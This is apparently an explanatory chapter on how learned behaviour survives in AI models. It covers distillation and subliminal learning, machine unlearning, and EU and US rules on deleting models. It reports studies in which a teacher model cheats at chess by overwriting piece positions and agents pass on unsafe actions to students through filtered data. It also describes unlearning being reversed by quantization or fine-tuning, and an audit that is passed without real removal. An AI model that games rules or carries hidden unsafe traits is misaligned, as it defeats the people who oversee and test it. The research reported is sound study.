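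The three researchers sorted 21 methods or groups of methods by where most of this work remained. They put none in the category for safe stopping and recovery, which they take to mean that research on general robot models has not yet made these problems a central goal. The sorting required judgment, and all three initially agreed on only 10 of the 21. But most disagreements were about whether the main difficulty was matching the controls or handling contact, so they don't undermine the point about safety.

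### From simulation to a physical robot

A robot can practise in simulation without breaking anything, but a simulator only approximates friction, motor delays and camera images. A policy that learned to hold a cup very lightly in simulation may drop a real one.

A common remedy is to vary properties such as friction and lighting during the policy's training, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range it covers. Berner and colleagues similarly varied the heroes' starting gold, speed and armour in Dota 2 to prepare OpenAI Five for unpredictable human opponents.

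Researchers can also have the policy learn information that means the same in simulation and reality. Sridhar, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Transfer via Behavior-Aligned Representations*, tested several kinds, including boxes around objects and the path of the robot's hand. Adding such information improved task progress by 28% for policies pretrained in simulation and then used on a different, physical robot. This figure measures the benefit of the added information, not how much performance the policies lost by leaving the simulator.

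### A different model

Distillation can transfer behaviour to a model of a different size or design. Developers record the outputs of one model, the teacher, and train another, the student, to reproduce them. In the experiments described earlier, Chen and colleagues used a form of distillation when they trained a robot policy to match how a frozen copy of its predecessor responded to old instructions.

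The student can learn from the teacher's final choices, called hard labels, or from the probabilities the teacher gives to all the options, called soft labels. Suppose a teacher grasps a cup by the rim with probability 0.7 and by the handle with probability 0.3. A single hard label might be just "rim", while a soft label shows that the handle is also a reasonable choice.

In language models, developers can't always control what the student learns by choosing what the examples contain. Cloud and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning.

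van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated one of the main experiments. They instructed a teacher to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter removed any response that was not in the required format. The researchers trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining responses and asked it to name its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a second student on numbers from the same model without the instruction.

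The effect appeared again, and was stronger for politicians than for animals. A Qwen student trained on the comparison numbers mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers. When the numbers came from a teacher instructed to love Trump, the student mentioned him in about 78% of its answers. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish the numbers of a teacher instructed to love pandas from the comparison numbers, scoring 0.53 where chance is 0.5.

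However, the effect was weaker in Google's Gemma model and almost absent in Ministral. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teacher models that favoured those animals.

### Why can unrelated data carry a trait?

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about models that start from the same weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise the theorem as showing that, under suitable conditions, training on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher.

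Suppose the teacher and student are both copies of the two-weight controller and start with the weights (0.5, 0.5). The teacher then learns a "trait", a lower output for the input (1, 0). Its weights become (0.3, 0.5), so its output for that input falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

The student is trained only to copy the teacher's output for the input (1, 1), never for (1, 0). For (1, 1), the teacher's output is 0.8 and the student's starts at 1. Each training step lowers both of the student's weights equally until they reach (0.4, 0.4). The student now outputs 0.4 for the input (1, 0), so it has picked up half of the teacher's trait from an example that did not contain it.

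This works for a simple reason. Let d be the change in the teacher's weights. For an input x, the first training step changes the student's weights by 0.1·(d·x)·x, where d·x multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore

0.1·(d·x)²

A square can't be negative, so the first step never moves the student against the teacher's change. It may not move the student at all, as with the input (0, 1), for which teacher and student both output 0.5. The same reasoning holds approximately in a large network as long as the changes to the weights are small.

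If two large networks start from different random weights, the same position in their checkpoints can have a different function in each, so this argument no longer applies. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) suggest in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that language models pass on traits through accidental connections between a trait and particular numbers, which a student shares only if its weights are similar to the teacher's. When they added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student, the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. If the transfer depended on meaningful links, such as one between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened it.

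### Does the student need the same starting model?

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Later experiments suggest that a shared starting model makes the effect much stronger but isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many small language models with 160 million parameters under different settings. They counted how often a student's preference was stronger than in every comparison student, and by how much its preference had increased in those cases:

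| What teacher and student shared | Share of students above every comparison student | Median increase in those cases (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the data, but not the starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The increases leave out the unsuccessful cases, so the typical effect between unrelated models was even smaller. The effect can still be visible with enough data. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. A Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student named them in only a few percent, but it had not named cats once in 1,000 answers before the training.

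Some transfer may remain partly because the numbers contain more information than they appear to. Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the sequences with random ones that appeared equally often, which removed any pattern in their order. In their 160-million-parameter models, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained, compared with only 5% to 36% in another family of models.

How the student is trained also matters. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. It also depended on the hidden instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when these instructions were the same as in training, but in 12.9% when the researchers removed them. Before training, the model had named wolves in 8.9%.

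Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights, so transfer doesn't always require LoRA. But their models were much smaller than those of Nief and colleagues, and the dependence on instructions suggests that the transfer is often fragile.

### Skills and cheating

Most experiments on subliminal learning tested simple preferences, which a short instruction could also have produced. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a skill could pass in the same way. They taught a language model, the teacher, to predict the outputs of a small random network that turned four numbers into four others. No model could have learned this skill in pretraining, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn it well.

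The student started from the same model and trained on the teacher's word lists and answers to ordinary questions, with all digits removed. Its predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only with soft labels. With hard labels, the student learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions were no better than guessing the average.

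The researchers also tested cheating at chess, a habit that could matter more in practice. They made a teacher cheat in a game it could win only by breaking the rules, for example by overwriting the positions of the pieces. Students trained on that teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from teachers without this habit tried to in at most 7.3% of games, so the training method alone doesn't explain the increase.

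*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports a similar result for software agents. A student model learned its teacher's tendency to choose an unsafe action from records of safe tasks, even after the researchers filtered out words connected with the action.

According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), earlier work had studied the effect only in language models, so these results may not apply to robot policies. But many VLAs start from a publicly available pretrained model, so a robot teacher and student could easily share one. The student might then learn an unwanted movement even if every recording of it had been removed.

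## What remains when the training data is deleted?

Deleting the training data after training does not change what a frozen model does. If A is the training procedure, D the data and s the random choices made along the way, training computes

θ = A(D, s)

while the arm in use computes π(o; θ), its response to the observation o. This response depends on the parameters θ and no longer on D.

The parameters can also reveal information about the deleted recordings. In *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models Through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning*, Gogineni and Nadimi (2025) call deletion from storage inadequate for this reason and point to two kinds of attack. In membership inference, an attacker uses the model's responses to estimate whether a particular example was in the training data. In model inversion, the attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like.

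### Copies, leftovers and later training

Even if the company deletes the checkpoint along with the recordings, what the robot learned may survive in other places:

| What may survive | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Older checkpoints and backups | The skill as it was when someone saved them, ready to return after a rollback |
| Copies on other robots | The same skill, until each robot receives a new version |
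| Fine-tuned copies | Whatever the further training left in place |
| Students trained on the model's outputs | Behaviour learned from those outputs, possibly including traits that nobody can find in them |
| Replay buffers and external memory | Some of the recordings themselves, or notes based on them |
| Settings calculated from the data | The scale of the robot's movements, for example |

If the robot goes on training, deleting the data can have a delayed effect. A skill can survive the deletion and then disappear months later, when someone teaches the robot something else, because there are no old recordings to replay during the new training. But the loss isn't guaranteed, because a frozen copy of the old policy can partly replace the missing recordings, as it did in Chen and colleagues' experiments.

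Deleting too much data can also hinder a proper removal. Suppose one operator recorded 20 of the 200 cup demonstrations and now wants their influence removed from the robot. The company can retrain the arm on the other 180 only if it still has them. According to Gogineni and Nadimi, most methods that avoid full retraining also use the data that is meant to stay.

### Exact unlearning

Retraining without the unwanted data is the simplest form of exact unlearning. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, define the goal in terms of probabilities. Let d be the data to delete, D the remaining data, A the training procedure and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

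Pr[U(A(D ∪ d), d) ∈ S] = Pr[A(D) ∈ S]

Training on all the data and then unlearning d must produce each possible model with the same probability as training without d from the start.

The definition compares probabilities because training is partly random. Two runs on the same recordings usually start from different weights and use the examples in a different order, so they end with different parameters. A mismatch between two checkpoints therefore doesn't prove that their training data differed.

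Matching checkpoints don't prove that the data were the same either. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) gives the example of fitting a straight line to points that lie exactly on it. Removing one point and refitting gives the same line, so nobody can tell from the line whether the point was included. For the same reason, an inspector may be unable to confirm from a robot's weights alone that its maker retrained it without certain recordings, so the evidence has to come from the training procedure.

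A company can sometimes avoid retraining from scratch by going back to a checkpoint from before it added the unwanted recordings, then repeating the later training without them. It can't expect an exact result from subtracting the training steps that used those recordings, because every later step started from weights that the recordings had already influenced.

Differential privacy limits how much any single example can affect the trained model, but it doesn't meet the definition of exact unlearning. The limit is set by a number, ε, with a smaller ε allowing less influence. As Bourtoule and colleagues point out, exact unlearning would require ε = 0, and a model trained under that limit could not learn anything from its data.

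Retraining is costly, and it can also change how a model behaves. Achille, Kearns and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI model disgorgement* that the change can be large enough to disrupt other systems that depend on the model, even if it was retrained on the same data. The maker of a robot arm would probably have to repeat the arm's safety tests after every retraining.

How hard it is to remove the influence of unwanted data also depends on the stage of training at which the data was used. A company that fine-tuned a vision-language-action model (VLA) on its own recordings can return to the pretrained model and fine-tune it again without the unwanted data. If the unwanted data was in the pretraining images and text, the company would need that whole dataset and the computing power to repeat the pretraining.

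### Why the behaviour may come back

If the company retrains the arm on the remaining 180 demonstrations, the arm will still pick up cups. This is the correct result, because a robot trained without the operator's 20 recordings would have learned the skill from the others. Achille and colleagues make the same point about a model that distinguishes cats from dogs. After forgetting one photo of a dog, the model should give that photo the same label as a model that was never trained on it, and that label will probably still be "dog".

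Game agents that learn by trial and error can replace deleted experience by playing more games. OpenAI's second Dota 2 agent, Rerun, used none of the first agent's games but became the stronger player. Deleting the first agent's games and retraining would therefore not have removed the ability to play Dota 2.

Bogen and colleagues argue that much of the confusion about unlearning comes from treating different aims as if they were the same. A company might want to remove particular data, remove a general concept or ability, or suppress an output. For the robot arm, these would mean:

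| Aim | What the company might do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Remove data | Retrain without one operator's recordings | The skill, learned from other recordings |
| Remove a concept | Try to make the arm unable to grasp anything by the rim | Parts of the skill learned from similar objects |
| Suppress an output | Stop the gripper whenever it approaches a rim | The whole skill, still in the parameters |

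Removing data works on examples that someone can identify before training starts, but a concept has no clearly bounded set of examples. To get rid of the rim grasp, the company could delete every recording in which the operator lifts a cup by the rim, but the arm might still learn the same movement from recordings of bowls and buckets. If the company deletes those too, the arm may lose skills that the company wanted to keep.

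The image generator CommonCanvas can produce pictures that resemble Mickey Mouse, even though its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences and the data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of him. The data did include people's own photos, some of them from places such as Disney World. Bogen and colleagues note that CommonCanvas comes close to the model a company would get by retraining without the copyrighted images.

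A model can also produce removed information by combining what remains with what a user supplies. In one example, a company retrains a model without a person's records. A user then gives the model that person's address and other details, and the model infers the person's health from the records of similar people.

Suppression has the opposite weakness. A filter can block an unwanted output without retraining, but the information stays in the model and may appear in the output in situations the filter doesn't recognise. The filter also needs some information about what it blocks. A program that keeps a robot away from knives must be able to recognise a knife, so the system as a whole must retain information about what knives look like.

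Even removing one person's data, the narrowest aim, requires deciding which data belongs to that person. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's images should cover family photos, or photos where the person appears only in the background. Recordings from a household robot would often raise this question, because a visitor may walk into view while the robot is learning to load a dishwasher.

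### Training in shards

Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training to reduce the computation that exact unlearning requires. Developers divide the data into shards that share no examples and train a separate model on each. The models never exchange updates, so an example can influence only the model trained on its shard. In use, all the models respond to the same input, and a program combines their responses, for instance by majority vote.

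With 10 equal shards, deleting one recording means retraining one model, or one tenth of the system. Several deletions together usually affect several shards. A random deletion misses any given shard with probability 0.9, so ten random deletions all miss it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The average number of models to retrain is therefore

10·(1 − 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 6.5

With 30 deletions it is about 9.6, so sharding saves almost no time. This fits the finding of Bourtoule and colleagues that sharding saves time only while the number of deletion requests is less than about three times the number of shards.

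Slicing reduces retraining a little further. The developers divide each shard into, say, ten slices. They train the model on slice 1 and save a checkpoint, then train on slices 1 and 2 and save another, and continue until the model has trained on all ten. If every stage makes the same number of passes through its data, the ten stages take 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of work. Deleting a recording in slice 10 requires repeating only the last stage, which takes 10 units, while deleting one in slice 1 requires repeating all ten stages. Averaged over the ten slices, the calculated amount of retraining is 38.5 units, or 70% of the shard's training.

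The saving is larger if developers put the data people are most likely to withdraw into the last slices. A robot company could start with recordings made by its own staff and add recordings from customers' homes last.

Bourtoule and colleagues tested SISA with 20 shards of 50 slices each. They compared it with retraining a single model from scratch:

| Data | Deletion requests | Speed-up | Loss of accuracy |
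|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping records) | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| SVHN (photos of house numbers) | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| ImageNet (photos in 1,000 categories) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

For the ImageNet figure, an answer is correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. Accuracy fell so far because each model saw too few examples of each category. Starting from a pretrained network reduced the drop in accuracy to about 2 points, but the guarantee no longer covers the data used for pretraining.

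SISA is poorly suited to large robot policies. With ten shards, it would need ten copies of π0.5, which has 3.35 billion parameters. The copies would take up 67 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, and the robot would have to run all ten before every movement. Keeping a checkpoint for each of ten slices per shard would take 670 GB. Each copy would also learn from only a tenth of the recordings, which makes memorisation more likely.

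Combining the models' responses is also harder for robots. Bourtoule and colleagues ran their tests on classification, where models can vote for a category. Robot policies output movements, and averaging movements can be dangerous. If half of the models steer the gripper left around a vase and half steer it right, the average movement goes into the vase.

SISA also doesn't make it easy to delete a whole skill. If 200 recordings of one task are spread randomly over ten shards, deleting them will affect every shard. Putting them all in one shard would limit the retraining to one model, but the other nine would not have been trained on the task and could outvote the one that had. Gogineni and Nadimi note that SISA's accuracy tends to be notably low when the shards contain different kinds of data. Researchers are still looking for better arrangements. *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through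 SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026), for example, develops variants for removing an entire class from a classifier.

A more practical version for robots might use one shared, frozen pretrained model and add a small set of trained weights for each shard, or group of recordings. Achille and colleagues describe such systems with thousands of shards, in which developers can delete a shard's added weights without retraining anything else. A robot company could keep separate weights for each household and delete them when a customer leaves. The robots would benefit less from each other's experience, and the shared model would still contain whatever it learned in pretraining.

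According to *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021), SISA guarantees exact deletion only if deletion requests don't depend on the models that the company has published. People can easily break this condition, for example by asking for deletion because a model revealed something about them. The paper extends the guarantee to such cases by choosing the shards independently of one another and adding further protection.

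Even if a company deletes someone's data from a model correctly, an attacker who has access to the model both before and after the deletion may be able to work out whose data it was by comparing the two versions.

Liu suggests a simpler approach for large models, collecting deletion requests and satisfying them all at the next regular retraining, perhaps once a year. The withdrawn data would keep influencing the model until then, and some privacy laws give companies only a few months to respond.

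### The right to erasure in the European Union

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right to have a company erase their personal data, with some exceptions. Whether this right extends to a model trained on the data is still debated. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read the right as requiring a company to delete an entire model at one person's request, since the model was usually trained on thousands of other people's data as well.

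Suppressing information is sometimes enough. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that Google had to stop showing certain search results to users in the EU but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep the GDPR applied consistently across countries. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), requested by the Irish data protection authority, concludes that an AI model trained on personal data is not always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain such data through queries, intentionally or not. In judging this, the authorities have to consider every means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

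The EDPB's test concerns what people can get out of the model, much like the Munich court's question about song lyrics, while exact unlearning concerns what data went into it. A robot policy that learned to load a dishwasher from home videos could pass the EDPB's test and keep the skill if nobody can recover a face or a floor plan from it, even though the videos shaped its parameters.

If a company trained a model unlawfully, the consequences depend partly on whether the model still contains personal data. If it does and the same company uses it, the authorities judge case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If another company uses it, the authorities should consider whether that company appropriately checked how the developer obtained the data. This could apply to a robot maker that builds on someone else's VLA. If the developer has made the model anonymous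 and its operation involves no personal data, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to that operation, and the earlier breach should not affect it.

Kagan, a lawyer at Fox Rothschild, writes that under the opinion the authorities can impose measures ranging from fines and temporary limits to deletion of the whole dataset or the model itself, if that is proportionate. The law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024* adds that an authority could order a company to retrain the model. The opinion sets no fixed penalty and leaves the choice of measure to national authorities.

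### Orders to delete models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has in several cases ordered companies to delete models along with the data. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel recount that in 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from information the company had collected from consumers without the necessary notice and consent.

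The order against Everalbum, which made the photo app Ever, separately covered several places where learned information can survive. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the company had to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts, the lists of numbers it had calculated without users' express consent to describe their faces, and any face recognition models developed with users' photos or videos.

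Mintz (2024), another law firm, reports that the order covered models developed "in whole or in part" with the illegally collected data and gave the company 90 days to comply. In January 2022, the company, by then called Paravision, confirmed that it had deleted them.

This wording covers a model if the data contributed to it. Nobody has to prove that the model memorised anything or that someone could extract a photo from it. A fine-tuned copy also seems to be covered, since it starts from parameters that the data helped to set. It is less clear whether the wording covers a student model that learned only from the original model's outputs.

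In 2022, the FTC imposed similar terms on WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo, requiring them to delete any models derived from children's data, even though it had not accused Kurbo of training a model on that data, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out.

The case closest to household robots involved Amazon's Ring, which sells home security cameras. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the FTC's proposed order required Ring to delete data products, including algorithms, derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. A robot that learns from recordings of people's homes could lead to a similar dispute.

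In 2026, model deletion was still not automatic. In March, the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid and its parent company, Match, over photos that OkCupid gave the AI company Clarifai in 2014 to train face recognition. According to Biometric Update's *FTC order bars OkCupid from misleading users about biometric data sharing*, the settlement prohibits both companies from misrepresenting how they handle personal data but includes no civil penalty. The article mentions no requirement to delete models.

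Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* reports that Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of wrongdoing, certified in April that it had deleted the data, including 3 million photos it had received twelve years earlier. The company also told a member of Congress that it had deleted any models trained on the photos. It did not respond to questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them, so it is unclear whether other systems had learned from those models before they were deleted.

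## Can a behaviour be trained out of the weights?

Retraining a model without the unwanted data takes a lot of computation, and the model may still learn the behaviour from the remaining data. Developers can instead train the finished model a little further until the behaviour stops. This often changes what the model does, but showing that the behaviour has left the weights is much harder. In language models, where researchers have tested this most directly, brief further training restored much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

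Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's parameters to make it resemble a model that never saw the unwanted data. Some methods come with a proof that, under certain assumptions, the resulting model is similar to one retrained without that data, but Bogen and colleagues point out that nearly all of these methods apply to supervised models such as classifiers. For robots and game agents, the evidence comes mainly from experiments.

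### Making an agent forget a place

*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) considers agents that train in many environments, such as different people's homes. If one owner withdraws permission, the agent should forget that home and keep its skills everywhere else. The paper defines forgetting an environment as performing worse in it.

Their agents estimated Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and normally took the action with the highest estimate.

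In one of their two methods, the agent first wanders through the unwanted environment at random. A skilled agent would go straight to the goal and record too few situations. Training on these records then minimises

L = E_unwanted[maxₐ |Q′(s, a)|] + E_other[maxₐ |Q′(s, a) − Q(s, a)|]

Here E is an average over situations, Q is the old estimate and Q′ is the new one. The left-hand term pushes all the values in the unwanted environment towards zero, which leaves the agent little reason to prefer one action to another. The other term keeps the values elsewhere close to their old ones. The researchers calculate this second term on a sample of situations because covering all of them would take too long.

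The other method changes the environment. A second learning program alters what happens after the agent's actions, for example by adding fake obstacles, and the agent trains in the altered version. The second program earns a reward based on how much the agent's policy has changed and how well the agent still does in other environments. The cycle then repeats. The agent ends up with false knowledge of the original environment.

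Ye and colleagues tested both methods in a grid world, a simulated household and a three-dimensional maze. In the grid world, the value-lowering method raised the average number of steps to the goal in the unwanted environment from 19.34 to 55.8 and lowered the reward from −44 to −273.5. Results in the other environments changed little. The value-lowering method took 18.8 seconds to remove one environment out of twenty, the altered-environment method took 20.2 seconds, and retraining took 198.6 seconds. The altered-environment method disturbed performance less than the value-lowering method in some of the remaining environments.

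They also tried both methods on a film recommender that treated each user as an environment. One method cut its accuracy for the user who left from 92% to 69% and the other cut it to 64%, while its accuracy for other users stayed about the same. But in a simulated aircraft landing, both methods tripled the number of collisions with obstacles.

### Performing badly is not the same as never having trained

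Retraining exposes a problem with this definition. Ye and colleagues retrained agents from scratch without the unwanted environment, and these agents did nearly as well in it as the original agent. They had learned to avoid obstacles and head for the target in the other environments, and those skills also worked in the unwanted one.

Ye and colleagues conclude that retraining is the wrong standard for their purpose. But if the goal is an agent that resembles one that never trained there, their unlearning made the agent worse by the one measure compared, the number of steps. The original agent already took about as many steps as the retrained one, and unlearning widened the difference.

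If an agent does unusually badly in one home, an observer might guess that the owner had asked for removal. Ye and colleagues looked at a different privacy risk, that someone could work out the layout of a place from the agent's movements. On a grid of 25 squares, their program recovered about half the layout before unlearning and a fifth afterwards. Unlearning therefore improved privacy against that kind of observer, but the result does not show that the weights no longer contain the layout.

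Training a model to do worse can also push it past its untrained state. The simplest such method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step so that the error grows, and it has no built-in stopping point at the untrained state. Suppose the two-weight controller has nearly learned task A and outputs 0.9 where the target is 1. Each reversed step multiplies the error by 1.2. After 13 steps the output is about −0.07, close to the 0 of an untrained controller, but after 20 steps it is −2.8.

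### Making an agent forget recordings

Many robots learn from stored recordings instead of live trial and error. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for making such agents forget a set of trajectories, which are complete recordings of situations, actions and rewards.

TrajDeleter works in two phases. The forgetting phase trains the agent to maximise

E_keep[Q′] − λ·E_forget[Q′]

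so the agent learns to take valuable actions in situations from the recordings it keeps, and poor ones in situations from the recordings it should forget. The number λ sets the balance and was 1 in the main tests. Because this can make the agent unstable, a second phase brings its value estimates for the remaining recordings back towards those of the original agent.

The researchers tested the method with six learning algorithms on three simulated robots that had to move forward as fast as possible: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a running "half-cheetah". Unlearning took about 1.5% of the time needed for retraining. For the hopper, it took 3.4 minutes instead of 200. After unlearning, the agents' average scores were within about 2% of those of retrained agents.

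To check for removal, Gong and colleagues built an audit. They trained several copies of the original agent a little further on all the recordings, including the unwanted ones. They then compared the values that these copies and the unlearned agent assigned along each unwanted recording. If the unlearned agent's values fell clearly outside the range of the copies, the recording counted as removed. When they asked agents to forget 5% of the recordings, the audit still detected the following shares of them:

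| Method | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without them | 3.7% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Further training on the other recordings | 73.2% | 45.6% | 57.8% |
| Further training with random rewards for them | 41.8% | 18.8% | 17.1% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.9% | 0.6% | 10.3% |

Continuing to train without the data has little effect, as the second row shows. In the hopper task, the audit still detected 73.2% of the recordings left out of further training, compared with 79.7% of those that remained in use.

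TrajDeleter's low figures are harder to interpret. With one algorithm on the hopper, the audit detected 9.8% of the unwanted recordings after retraining from scratch without them, and none after TrajDeleter. No method can remove more than that retraining does, so the audit must be measuring something other than removal. It tests whether an agent differs from agents trained on a recording, and TrajDeleter changes exactly the values that the audit compares. An agent can therefore pass by differing in a way that an agent never trained on the recording would not.

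The method also seems to have failed with one of the six algorithms, PLAS-P. The audit still detected 40% to 61% of the unwanted recordings in the hopper and walker tasks, compared with at most 4.3% after retraining with the same algorithm. Gong and colleagues suggest that the audit was inaccurate, since it sometimes recognised only about half of the recordings that PLAS-P agents had trained on. But missing recordings should make the audit's figures too low.

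### Robot policies in 2026

These early methods worked on small networks. In 2026, researchers began applying unlearning to VLAs, where an unwanted behaviour can depend on what the robot sees, how it connects the image with the instruction, and which movements it tends to make.

Ranjan and Polyzou (2026), in *VLA-Forget*, edit these parts one after another. Their method raises the error on unwanted examples and pushes the policy away from its old response to them, while holding its behaviour on other examples close to the original. They tested it on OpenVLA, using recordings from the Open X-Embodiment collection. Safety violations here are unsafe or forbidden actions in response to instructions designed to provoke them:

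| What the training changed | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|
| Vision part only | 65% | 12% |
| Connection between vision and language only | 75% | 15% |
| Language and action part only | 74% | 8% |
| All three | 78% | 5% |
| Gradient ascent, for comparison | 40% | 5% |

Gradient ascent suppressed the unwanted actions equally well but ruined much of the policy's other behaviour. The other rows suggest that the unwanted behaviour did not depend on a single part of the policy. Abbas and Seraj had found that a correction worked better when applied to the vision-language part alone than to two parts together, but they were repairing a single failure with a known cause.

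Compression can partly undo unlearning. Developers often quantize a robot's model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller computer. In a 4-bit format, each weight can take only 16 values within its range. If those values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5 and the change disappears. After 4-bit quantization, safety violations rose from 5% to 16% for models unlearned with gradient ascent and from 5% to 8% for those unlearned with VLA-Forget.

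The effect can be much larger in language models. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities, which tends to keep the weight changes small. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and 4-bit quantization raised this to 83%.

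Ranjan and Polyzou leave open whether their method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses the behaviour, and they warn that repeated requests could gradually damage the policy.

A different approach starts from the policy's internal features. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied robots that close the gripper on empty air and then carry on as if they held the object. They call this state hallucination. With a sparse autoencoder, they looked for features that were more active in these failures than in successes or other failures. For each feature, they calculated

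score = H − ½(S + F)

where H, S and F are its average peak activation in failures with hallucination, in clean successes and in other failures. The selection also favoured features that were weak in successes. The researchers chose five features to suppress and five linked with success to strengthen, each tied to a region of the image such as the gripper. They then trained a small set of added weights to change these activations:

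| Policy and test | Method | Attempts with hallucination | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Plus | Original | 70% | 26% |
| | Gradient ascent | 84% | 0% |
| | Feature unlearning | 44% | 58% |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | Original | 40% | 42% |
| | Gradient ascent | 60% | 5% |
| | Feature unlearning | 23% | 54% |

On a physical Franka arm, failures with hallucination fell by 22 percentage points across two settings. The policies kept an average of 89% of what they had previously done correctly. The repair is useful, but on average a third of the simulated attempts still contained a hallucination.

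The result is weaker evidence of removal. Lee and colleagues compared the new policy with the original one and with gradient ascent, but not with a policy that had never learned the fault. It is unclear what data would have to be left out to train such a policy. The autoencoder also stayed fixed during training, so a policy could lower the activations that the autoencoder measures while computing something similar in a direction the autoencoder does not cover.

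### A weakness in Go that kept returning

Tests with familiar examples can miss a behaviour that appears in a slightly different form. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, though the opponent was poor at ordinary Go. The best-known attack leads KataGo to form a ring of stones and misjudge how safe the ring is until it is too late to save it.

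KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others. For each defended program, they trained new attackers:

| Defence | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% |
| Nine rounds of training against successive attackers | 81% |
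| A network with a different design | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against the attacks they were built for, but none withstood attackers that could adapt to them. Most of the successful new attacks again exploited rings. Training had corrected KataGo's evaluation of particular positions but not its general error about rings. Testing only against the original attack would have made the defences look much more effective.

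The third row also shows that the weakness can occur in different sets of weights and different types of network, so a developer who starts again with a different design can still end up with it.

### Knowledge that returns in language models

Researchers have built tests of whether a language model lacks certain knowledge or just no longer shows it. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used facts that a model cannot infer from one another. After a method had supposedly removed all the facts, they briefly trained the model on some of them and tested it on the others. Correct answers could then come only from what was still in the weights, as in Zheng and colleagues' test for spurious forgetting.

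For facts learned in pretraining, this restored 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. Facts the researchers had added by fine-tuning were easier to remove. An experiment that plants a behaviour and then removes it can therefore make an unlearning method look more reliable than it is. This could matter for VLAs, which get much of their knowledge from pretraining.

*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) later compared many unlearning methods and found that 16 steps of further training undid even the best of them. Deeb and Roger's result resembles the fast recovery of Pi0's lost skills, but it is stronger evidence that something remained in the weights, because they kept the tested answers out of the new training.

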